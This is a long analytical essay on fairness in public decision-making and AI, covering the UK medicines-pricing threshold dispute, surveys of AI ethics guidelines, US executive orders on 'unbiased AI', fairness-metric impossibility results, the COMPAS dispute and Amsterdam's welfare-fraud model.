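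These are reasons for a higher threshold, but neither the department's consultation documents nor Murray's letter explains why the top should be £35,000 instead of £33,000 or £40,000. One expert told the Science Media Centre that the rise did not seem to rest on "any considered technical analysis" and that the threshold was now openly a matter of political negotiation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that parts of the deal, including the higher threshold, matched the longstanding demands of the American drug lobby almost perfectly. That doesn't prove that the lobby wrote them, but bargaining is the best explanation of the number. The old range was not calculated either, but it grew out of decisions about particular medicines, each of which NICE's committees had to explain.

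The department justified taking the power by arguing, in terms similar to Waldron's, that elected politicians should decide how much public money goes on medicines. Roberts agreed. But the department also explained that NICE would have had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care, whereas ministers could consider trade and investment. By changing who decides, the government also changed which reasons count, which is a clear example of Gutmann and Thompson's point. Whether tariffs are a relevant reason depends on whether the people affected are thinking as patients who share a limited health budget or as citizens who also need jobs, and Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition was written for people thinking as patients.

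The other conditions were met less well. DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 203 people and organisations who answered the consultation opposed removing NICE's duty to consult when ministers change the threshold. The government removed it anyway, arguing that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to ministers. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public, so the 76 per cent cannot stand in for a vote. In a June debate recorded by Westminster Brief, one MP complained that because the deal is not a free trade agreement, "We certainly do not get a proper vote on it."

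Publicity was poor as well. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, made a freedom of information request for the department's detailed impact assessment. The department refused, saying that publication would harm trade relations. Outsiders therefore cannot settle a very large disagreement about the deal's cost. Cross and colleagues estimate that the whole deal, including its targets for spending on medicines, will cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by 2036 and lead to 229,000 excess deaths if the money comes from other care. Murray puts the cost at about £1 billion over the current spending period. He objects that spending on new medicines would have grown anyway and that the money need not come from frontline services. Both objections are reasonable, but he declined to share the full modelling, even in confidence, with the MPs who had asked about the costs.

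The losers have complied and kept arguing, as proceduralists hope losers will. NICE applied the new threshold in April. *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence* (Pye, 2026) reports that two campaign groups threatened to go to court. The chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal was good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*), and by November the Office had agreed to look at the long-term finances. But the campaigners dispute the ministers' right to set the threshold as well as the threshold itself, so the new procedure has not yet produced the acceptance it was supposed to.

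### Fair principles for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has applied this way of thinking to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that developers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair, and that they can choose values for an AI system without first discovering the true moral theory. He suggested that they look for values many traditions already share, such as human rights, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or combine people's actual opinions by voting or a similar method. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise the popular idea that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find the list incomplete because it gives too little guidance when a system affects several people who want different things, and they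 think its supporters haven't justified it to everyone the system affects. They would align AI with the principles that come out of a fair process, and vary those principles with the setting. A developer who agrees still has to decide who takes part in that process, and there is no existing electorate for a system with users in a hundred countries.

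## Do AI ethics documents agree on more than words?

Gabriel suggested that developers could start from values many traditions already share. Several teams of researchers have collected AI guidelines and counted the principles in them to find out whether the people who write them share any values. Jessica Fjeld, who led one of these counts at Harvard, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 a new set of principles seemed to appear every other day. Each had some familiar vocabulary, she said, "but how similar was it really?"

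Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and others, and sorted their terms under eleven principles. Transparency appears in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appears in all 84, and solidarity appears in only six. Jobin and colleagues call this an emerging convergence, but they also found that the documents differ substantially on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice.

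AI ethics documents that call for transparency differ on what companies should disclose: their source code, the limits of their systems, their investments in AI or the name of whoever is responsible. To achieve it, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. Some drafters hold developers responsible, others designers or the whole industry, and they disagree about whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

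Only some of these differences are a problem for defenders of shared lists. A company and a campaign group can support the same disclosure rule for different reasons, as Sunstein would expect. Differences over what a principle means and how to apply it are more serious. Someone who thinks transparency requires publishing source code will rate Marta's bank differently from someone who thinks it requires a plain letter to the applicant.

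Later counts produced similar results. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) grouped 47 principles from 36 documents under eight themes. According to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, and privacy and accountability in all but one. *Worldwide AI ethics* also reports that a Chinese white paper allowed for AI to gather more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian strategy paper proposed a huge campaign to make people aware enough to consent. Both documents count towards the privacy theme. Fjeld's team also left out documents about a single application, such as facial recognition, which made the rest easier to compare but excluded the drafters most likely to be specific.

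Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 principles in them. Several researchers shared the reading, and then one of them reviewed all of it, so the coding was consistent but largely reflected one person's interpretation. In the earlier version, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), transparency again came first overall, but companies most often named reliability, governments named transparency, and campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations named fairness.

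The 2022 version also quotes definitions side by side. The Internet Society connects fairness with economic opportunities for everyone, while a set of principles from New Zealand connects it with not harming people unjustly. The invented city could meet the New Zealand definition by sparing innocent claimants needless checks, and still do nothing about economic opportunities. IBM's guide for designers says AI should fit the values of "your user group", whereas another document refers to technology that benefits "the people". The users of the city's software are its inspectors, so the software could be human-centred in IBM's sense even if no claimant was consulted.

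*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) quantitatively analyses 436 charters, the largest collection. It finds that some principles have spread to every kind of author, while others remain specific to certain groups. Gornet also describes charters as a means of communication and influence, which is a reason for caution about all the counts. A company that hopes to shape a future law has good reason to use the legislators' vocabulary, whatever it means by the words, and doing so commits it to little. Only 4.5 per cent of Corrêa's 200 documents proposed legally binding rules.

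### How counting can produce agreement

Researchers have to merge similar terms, such as "explainability" and "explicability", before they can count them. But Jobin and colleagues put sixteen terms under "justice and fairness", including consistency, non-discrimination, diversity, redress and the chance to challenge a decision. Suppose the city's finance department published a guideline on consistency, its equality office one on non-discrimination and the claimants' association one on appeals. All three would count as supporting justice and fairness, even though these groups disagree about what "fair" means.

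Merging also raises the total by arithmetic alone. If each of *n* terms appears in a share *p* of the documents, independently of the others, the share of documents with at least one of them is

$1 - (1 - p)^n$

If sixteen terms each appeared independently in one document out of ten, about 81 per cent of documents would contain at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The real figure for justice and fairness is also 81 per cent, but the match is a coincidence, since "fairness" is surely more common than one in ten and such terms tend to appear together. Still, a reader can't tell from the total alone whether the drafters shared one idea or had sixteen different ones.

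The 84 documents are also less independent than their number suggests. In 2018 a group led by Luciano Floridi published the AI4People framework, based on a comparison of six earlier sets of principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a review of guidelines, but Jobin and colleagues count it as a guideline, along with all six of the documents it compares. Their 84 also include guidelines from the EU expert group, which included Floridi, two versions of one text by the engineers' association IEEE, and three reports from the research institute AI Now. The United States and Britain supplied 40 per cent of the documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own.

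*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a survey of Chinese academic papers, suggests that a single set of guidelines can be cited far from where it was written. Of the 110 papers that referred to guidelines, 40 cited those of the EU expert group and 21 cited the Chinese government's own principles. Another 37 cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from his science fiction. An organisation that borrows a principle may believe in it, but using the same word doesn't commit it to the first author's interpretation.

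Reviews of AI ethics documents tend to leave out rare principles. Corrêa and colleagues started from a list drawn from earlier reviews and added a principle only if it came up more than ten times and didn't fit under an existing heading. Fjeld and colleagues said people frequently asked why sustainability wasn't more prominent, and answered that they hadn't found enough related material to make it a theme.

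What reviewers find depends heavily on where they stop merging and dropping principles. Papademas and colleagues compared ten reviews from 2018 to 2024, and the number of principles in the common core ranged from three, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), to ten. No principle is in every core, though fairness or justice is in nine. Some results also partly reflect principles the reviewers chose themselves. One team chose its four principles before it began. Another found eight and then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of the 93 studies it reviewed explicitly mentioned them. These additions gave it the same eleven principles as Jobin and colleagues.

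### The principle no company named

In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) compared 14 guidelines from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from companies to see how they differed. They counted a principle whether it appeared in a formal list or only in passing. Transparency and privacy were about equally common in all three groups, but other principles were more common in some groups than in others. The last column below shows the totals recalculated without the companies.

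| Principle | Public bodies (14) | Experts (14) | Companies (12) | Share of all 40 | Share without companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 | 78% | 89% |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 | 48% | 68% |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 | 43% | 57% |
| Being able to contest a decision | 7 | 8 | 1 | 40% | 54% |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 | 38% | 46% |
| Dignity | 6 | 7 | 0 | 33% | 46% |

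If common ground means the principles found in more than half the documents, then freedom, democracy and the right to contest a decision are excluded because the sample includes 12 company documents. A reviewer who collected fewer company documents would have reported a different consensus.

The zero for freedom probably overstates the gap, because five of the companies endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom. But most companies named privacy separately even though it is a human right too, so the omission of freedom still needs explaining. Rudschies and colleagues note that companies favour principles that are already law or that have a technical fix. They suspect self-interest, and argue that a principle chosen to serve its author's interests can't be called ethical. That seems too strong, since Marta still gets a clear letter even if her bank promised it only to reduce complaints.

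Each group contains so few documents that the comparison could also change with another sample. Corrêa and colleagues report that in Fjeld's study 88 per cent of private documents mentioned human rights, against 46 per cent of governmental ones. Rudschies and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with 42 per cent of companies and 79 per cent of public bodies mentioning them. Fjeld's sample had only eight company documents, so the choice of a few texts, or a slightly different definition of the category, could explain the reversal.

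A mention also does not show how much weight a principle carries. To address this, one study included in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) had two coders score each of 25 topics in 112 documents as absent, minor or major. This is better than counting mentions, but two organisations could both treat privacy and fairness as major topics and still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. Jobin and colleagues found such a conflict in the guidelines they read. Some drafters want larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while others want people to have more control over their data, including the power to withhold it.

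### From naming to measuring

The consensus narrows again when researchers try to measure the principles. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) searched computing research for ways to measure the eleven principles from Jobin's study and found 791 measures in 257 papers. Fairness had 367, transparency 167, privacy 112 and trust 84, together about 90 per cent of the total. Avoiding harm and responsibility, which each appear in 60 of the 84 guidelines, share the rest with five other principles.

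A principle can have few measures without being neglected. For example, a company can take responsibility without a metric by naming the person who will answer for its mistakes. Rismani and colleagues may also have missed some measures, since researchers don't always connect their work to one of the eleven principles. Still, if an organisation turns its list of principles into scores, a principle without a score can easily disappear from the results.

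Trust, by contrast, appears in only 28 of the guidelines but has more measures than avoiding harm, responsibility and the other five combined. Nearly all of these measures concern how users respond to a system. A few drafters warn that people who trust AI may scrutinise it less, so a higher trust score could be a bad sign.

The measures for a single principle can have little in common. Those for fairness include the ratio between two groups' loan approvals, the ratio of missed cases to false alarms, and how far users agree that they understand how the decision was made. Marta's bank could improve the last measure by rewriting its letters, without lending anyone more money.

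Only 213 of the measures, or 27 per cent, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where the threshold should be. Anyone who uses one of the other 578 has to decide how to interpret the result without guidance from the paper. Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as the model, to harm that the system's users experienced. This is good evidence that lists move disagreement into measures and thresholds, at least in academic research up to 2023. It can't show which measures companies and public authorities use.

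A catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is somewhat closer to practice. In *Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation Chasms*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) examined the 938 tools it listed in July 2025, which include software, checklists and training courses. The tools most often aimed for transparency, fairness and robustness, and very few dealt with environmental effects. The catalogue also lists 24 certification marks, most of which focus on testing and monitoring systems that are already built. By then it is late to ask the question de Zwart asked in Amsterdam, whether the city should have built something else.

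### What "unbiased" means in Washington

In October 2022 the Biden White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. One of its five principles was protection from algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when automated systems treat people worse, or affect them worse, without justification because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. An executive order in October 2023 made civil rights part of federal AI policy. In March 2024 the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies to look for and reduce such discrimination in any AI that affected people's rights.

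President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another, calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Mouser writes on the Blog of the APA that the *Blueprint* explained what it meant by discrimination using at least nine words that have since been effectively banned, including "ethnicity" and "equitable".

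The new meaning became more precise in July 2025, when an order entitled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. The models should seek the truth and be ideologically neutral. The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among that ideology's concepts. A model that brought up unconscious bias unprompted might therefore count as biased.

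OMB told agencies in December 2025 how to put these principles into their contracts, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Suppliers have to provide documents such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance sets no numerical pass mark, but under the July order a supplier that doesn't correct a breach may have to pay the cost of removing its model.

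The two meanings can lead to opposite verdicts on the same software. Suppose people ask an image generator for a picture of a surgeon and it nearly always draws a white man. An official who follows the *Blueprint* might call this biased and ask the developer to vary the pictures, while one who follows the 2025 order might call that request biased. Another order, from December 2025, objected on similar grounds to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying the law might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

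The change is less complete than the titles of the orders suggest. The Unbiased AI Principles cover language models, while the *Blueprint* was mainly about systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, so an agency could apply each meaning to a different kind of software. The *Blueprint* also didn't ask developers to depict historical figures such as Vikings inaccurately. Congress hasn't repealed the laws against discrimination, and OMB's general guidance from April 2025 still requires extra precautions for AI that significantly affects civil rights.

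This disagreement is open, since the July order's target is in its title. But a count of principles might hide it. Jobin and colleagues list "bias" as one of sixteen terms under justice and fairness, so a coder who went by the word alone would record both administrations as supporting that principle.

### What the overlap does achieve

The overlap in vocabulary is still real. Transparency appears in 73 of 84 documents from very different kinds of organisation, and reviewers' merging of a few near-synonyms can't explain all of that. All seven of the EU expert group's requirements have a counterpart among the principles that Papademas and colleagues found most often across the ten reviews.

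Shared words also affect which topics people have to address. In Corrêa's collection, transparency was not among the ten most common principles in 2014, but it has been the most common since 2018. A public body that says nothing about how its software works now has to explain why, as DWP did when it cited an exemption for the fields it withheld. Corrêa and colleagues cite Elizabeth Seger's argument that principles are a useful starting point for regulation because they bring a society's own culture into the new rules. Gornet finds that the EU's AI Act draws partly on ethics charters, especially the expert group's work.

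The words also rule out some conduct. A city that secretly used software to select claimants, and denied it when they asked, would fail on almost any reading of transparency. A few documents are more specific. Unity Technologies, which makes software for video games, promised not to knowingly develop AI tools that interfere with "normal, functioning democratic systems of government". People could argue about "knowingly" and "normal", but developing AI tools under a contract to keep people from voting would plainly break the promise.

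Very few people would disagree about cases as clear as that one, with or without a document. To show that the documents produce agreement on verdicts, researchers would have to give the same cases to the people who wrote or apply the documents, rather than compare texts. Each organisation could use its own guideline to judge the invented city's software twice, before and after the firm adjusted it to spare recent arrivals needless checks. The possible answers could be "pass", "fail" or "our guideline doesn't settle this". If most organisations chose the last answer, the documents would agree mainly on vocabulary.

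The study would need plenty of disputed cases, because easy ones inflate agreement. If two organisations each pass 90 per cent of systems, they will agree on 82 per cent of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). It would also need a comparison group that judged the cases without a guideline, since people might have agreed anyway. Asking for reasons only after the verdicts would show whether the organisations also agreed on their reasons. The researchers could also ask each organisation to predict what the others had decided. If organisations that had signed the same principles confidently predicted agreement and were wrong, that would be evidence that the shared words had hidden the disagreement from them.

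## Can fairness be measured without choosing between values?

Researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that software usually cannot be fair by everybody's measure, and the invented city's figures show why. Demanding such software is therefore unlikely to end the argument between the city's software firm and its equality office.

Before the firm adjusted it, the software flagged 800 settled residents and 400 recent arrivals, and was right about half of each. Statisticians would describe its performance in these terms:

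- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the software flags anyway. It flags 400 of the 7,200 settled residents whose claims are sound, or 5.6 per cent, and 200 of the 1,600 arrivals whose claims are sound, or 12.5 per cent.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the software misses. It misses half of the serious errors in each group.
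- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, which is 50 per cent in each group.
- Calibration applies to software that gives probabilities. If the software is calibrated, 30 per cent of the claims it scores at 0.3 contain an error, 60 per cent of those it scores at 0.6 do, and so on. It is calibrated within groups if this holds for residents and arrivals separately.

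The firm bases its case on positive predictive value (PPV). The equality office divides the number of needless checks by everyone in the group, including people whose claims contain errors, so its figures of 5 and 10 per cent are not false positive rates.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected these measures in one equation. Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, so that *pN* of them have the outcome. The software correctly flags the ones it doesn't miss, which gives the number of true positives:

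$TP = pN \times (1 - FNR)$

The other (1 − *p*)*N* people don't have the outcome, and the software wrongly flags some of them:

$FP = (1 - p)N \times FPR$

If the PPV is 0.8, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one, so

$FP = TP \times \frac{1 - PPV}{PPV}$

Substituting the first two expressions into the third and dividing by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

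$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first factor can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. One in ten claims from settled residents contains a serious error, so their factor is 1/9. For arrivals the rate is one in five, so the factor is 1/4. An arrival with a sound claim is therefore 2.25 times as likely to be checked as a settled resident with a sound claim, even though nobody designed the software to treat arrivals differently.

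The conflict is easier to see when base rates differ more. Suppose the software scores two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second have the outcome, and both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2. The first two rows of the table show the result, and the other two show ways to make the FPRs equal.

| | Have the outcome | Flagged rightly | Flagged wrongly | PPV | FNR | FPR |
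|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Second group | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Second group, with its FPR raised | 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| First group, with its FPR lowered | 500 | 100 | 25 | 80% | 80% | 5% |

Raising the second group's FPR to 20 per cent means flagging another 120 innocent people without catching anyone extra, and it cuts the group's PPV to 0.5. Lowering the first group's FPR to 5 per cent spares 75 innocent people, but keeping the PPV at 0.8 would mean missing 400 of the 500 people the software is meant to find. Better data might allow a better compromise. But as long as the base rates differ, only software that never raises a false alarm, or never catches anyone, can have equal PPVs, FNRs and FPRs.

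Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three fairness conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the software predicts perfectly.

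The proof needs little algebra. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of the people who have the outcome and *x* the average score of the rest. Then

$p = py + (1-p)x$

which rearranges into

$x = \frac{p}{1-p} \times (1-y)$

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Equal base rates make success possible but don't guarantee it. For instance, giving everyone the same score could succeed, but it would be useless to a city deciding whose claim to check.

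Both proofs also apply to decisions made without a computer. Caseworkers who pick out claims by hand also have an FPR and a PPV, so the city can't avoid the conflict by dropping the software.

### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems came out of an argument about American courts. COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and judges in some places consult the score when deciding whom to release before trial. The questionnaire doesn't ask about race. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, looked up who had been arrested again within two years, and called the tool biased against Black people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was fair. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts any score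 above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Not arrested again, but scored above 4 (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again, but scored 4 or below (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Scored above 4 and arrested again (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have scored above 4, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have scored 4 or below. Northpointe relied on the last row. Defendants who scored above 4 reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, with a slightly higher rate among Black defendants. Other researchers added that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race.

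Northpointe and ProPublica each correctly measured the quantity they chose. Northpointe's measure is relevant to a judge who sees a score of 7 and wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's is relevant to a defendant who isn't going to reoffend and wants to know the risk of going to jail anyway.

Chouldechova concluded that the unequal error rates were a direct consequence of using a tool with equal PPVs on groups with different base rates. This explains part of the gap. With equal PPVs and FNRs, the equation still gives a Black FPR about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the FNRs also differed.

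Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for high risk too low and should have counted only the highest scores. When ProPublica did this, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high-risk. Chouldechova also doubted that a higher cut-off would suit the courts, citing estimates that releasing someone who reoffends costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. By the cut-off rule, even the lowest estimate would justify flagging anyone with more than a 28 per cent chance of reoffending.

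ProPublica's data had a more serious flaw. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it barely changes the error rates, because each is calculated only from people who reoffended or only from people who didn't. But if the error rates stay the same, PPV, the share of all flagged defendants who reoffended, drops from 61 per cent to about 52. The correction therefore weakens ProPublica's charge less than it weakens the general impression that the tool was reliable.

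All these figures count an arrest as proof of reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and some of the white "false positives" are people who offended and weren't caught. The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, so a court can't use them to check whether the records are right.

### How close can the measures get?

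A practical compromise may be to meet fairness measures approximately rather than exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that software can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. But in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell and colleagues showed that many models can meet several supposedly incompatible measures if people accept a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. They found such models for five real datasets.

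Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 40 per cent. The software flags 475 people in the first group, 390 of them correctly, and 420 in the second, 328 of them correctly. The positive predictive values are 82 and 78 per cent, the false negative rates 22 and 18 per cent, and the false positive rates 17 and 15 per cent. A regulator who allowed gaps of five percentage points would pass this software on all three measures.

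The same arithmetic suggests that the COMPAS gaps were much wider than necessary. With Broward County's base rates, the equation allows positive predictive values of 64 per cent for Black defendants and 58 per cent for white defendants, false negative rates of 40 and 34 per cent, and false positive rates of about 36 and 31 per cent. Those figures may not have been achievable with the information in the questionnaire. Getting near them would probably also have required a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white defendants, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

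If error rates only have to be roughly equal across groups, someone must again choose a threshold for how much they may differ. Suppose software has a positive predictive value of 95 per cent and a false negative rate of 5 per cent for two groups with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. The false positive rates are then 5 and 1.25 per cent. The gap is less than four percentage points, but innocent people in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged. A regulator who looks at differences will pass this software, while one who looks at ratios, as the American four-fifths rule does, may fail it.

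So when base rates differ only moderately, a committee can sometimes roughly satisfy everyone, and it should check whether it can before announcing a dilemma. If it can't, the freedom to choose a metric is open to abuse. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes "fairness hacking", in which people pick whichever metric makes their software look fair. A firm like the city's could report its equal PPVs and leave out the FPRs without giving a single false number.

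### Coins in two rooms

The theorems don't rule out a correct choice between the measures. A hospital with one free bed can't admit two patients, but there may still be a right answer about who should have it. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that people who speak of a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates assume that both matter. Long argues that equal false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness, in which case giving them up is no loss.

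Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further with a thought experiment. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. An algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose coin is labelled above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better, so it seems perfectly fair.

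Hedden imagines an algorithm that predicts heads for anyone whose coin is labelled with a chance of heads above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as labelled, half the people in each room throw heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, the false negative rate is 10 per cent against 40, and the share of heads predictions that are correct is 75 per cent against 60. The algorithm does better in room A because the coins there are easier to predict. Hedden checks eleven proposed criteria of fairness, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. If the algorithm is nevertheless perfectly fair, fairness can't require any of the criteria it violates.

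This is a strong argument against treating equal error rates as part of the definition of fairness. Hedden accepts that unequal rates can still be a warning sign, since a gap may show that software relies on race or a stand-in for it. He also admits that rooms are unlike races, because people haven't been oppressed for centuries over which room they are in, and the room doesn't affect the coin.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the label describes a person's own coin, whereas most predictions about people come from data about others. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers might follow 1,000 other 50-year-olds, count the deaths and give everyone of that age the same figure. They think predicting this way conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual. A fair system might then have to meet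 extra conditions, such as spreading the harm of its mistakes evenly.

Hedden can partly answer this reply, because he also imagines sorting real defendants into the two rooms at random. Their scores could come from any data about past behaviour, and the error rates could still differ between the rooms without unfairness to either. But he assumes that each person's score is their true probability, which COMPAS's developers can't promise. The reply therefore exposes a weakness in his argument, though it doesn't establish which extra conditions fairness requires.

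Calibration, the one measure Hedden does not reject, has also been criticised. People often defend it by saying that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose 100 arrivals have a score of 0.5 and 50 of their claims contain errors, as calibration requires. If 35 of the errors come from the 50 arrivals under 40, and 15 from the 50 who are older, the same score means a 70 per cent risk for the younger arrivals and a 30 per cent risk for the older ones. The city could also calibrate by age, then by disability and every combination of the two. But only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because one possible group is the people it gets wrong.

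A defender can reasonably answer that the city should check calibration for the groups that matter morally, since nobody needs it for left-handed claimants born on a Tuesday. But choosing those groups requires a value judgment. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* objects more bluntly that when people hire staff without software, a lack of calibration doesn't by itself strike most of us as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why software should be different.

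The philosophers in this debate give reasons that others can test, which suggests that choosing a metric isn't just a matter of taste. But they haven't agreed on a metric, and a city that waited for them to agree might never check a fairness claim.

### Changing what a flag does

Chouldechova's paper also contains a formula for the harm that unequal error rates cause. Suppose a court gives everyone scored as risky the maximum penalty, $t_{max}$, and everyone else the minimum, $t_{min}$. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference between the two groups' penalties is

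$(t_{max} - t_{min}) \times (FPR_1 - FPR_2)$

In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by 21 percentage points. If a risky score meant 60 days in jail and a safe one 10, harmless Black defendants would spend an average of about 11 more days in jail than harmless white defendants. If the court cut the longer stay to 15 days, the difference would fall to about one day with no change in the scores. If a risky score led to help with housing instead of jail, a high false positive rate might be an advantage.

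Ben Green argues for this kind of reform in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He thinks researchers run into the impossibility because they study one decision in isolation and accept everything around it. His first remedy is to ask why the groups' base rates differ and address the causes. His second is to change the decision so that a bad prediction does less damage, for example by jailing fewer people before trial. Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion through a different argument. He suggests that if congestion charges fall hardest on poorer drivers, a city can keep the charge and cut poorer people's taxes.

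Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Jailing people for crimes they might commit is controversial even when error rates are equal. Equal error rates also don't help when software doesn't work. Narayanan describes a hiring tool that gave job applicants much better scores if someone digitally added a bookshelf behind them. A tool like that could be equally bad at judging applicants of every race and sex and still pass a bias audit. He would use fairness metrics to diagnose a system, never as constraints it must satisfy.

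Narayanan also explains why metrics appeal to reformers. Redistribution is a partisan subject in the United States, and recasting it as a technical question seems to avoid a political fight. He calls this a "back door for values". The phrase aptly describes how people build a disagreement into a metric, though in his account they often don't realise they are doing so.

Green's proposal avoids the mathematical conflict but is harder to carry out. A court can change its software's cut-off in an afternoon, but abolishing most pretrial detention takes a legislature, and voters disagree about that at least as much as statisticians disagree about false positive rates. In the meantime, someone still has to choose a cut-off. The proposal is most useful before anyone has built the software, when a city can still decide what happens to the people the software flags.

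### What Amsterdam measured

Amsterdam's officials had that opportunity in 2019, when they began work on Smart Check. They knew about earlier Dutch scandals, and according to Lighthouse Reports the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures:

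| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city preferred the third measure to the second, which it thought was mainly about efficiency. On the city's measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 29 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged for investigation, but on the FPR they were 70 per cent more likely.

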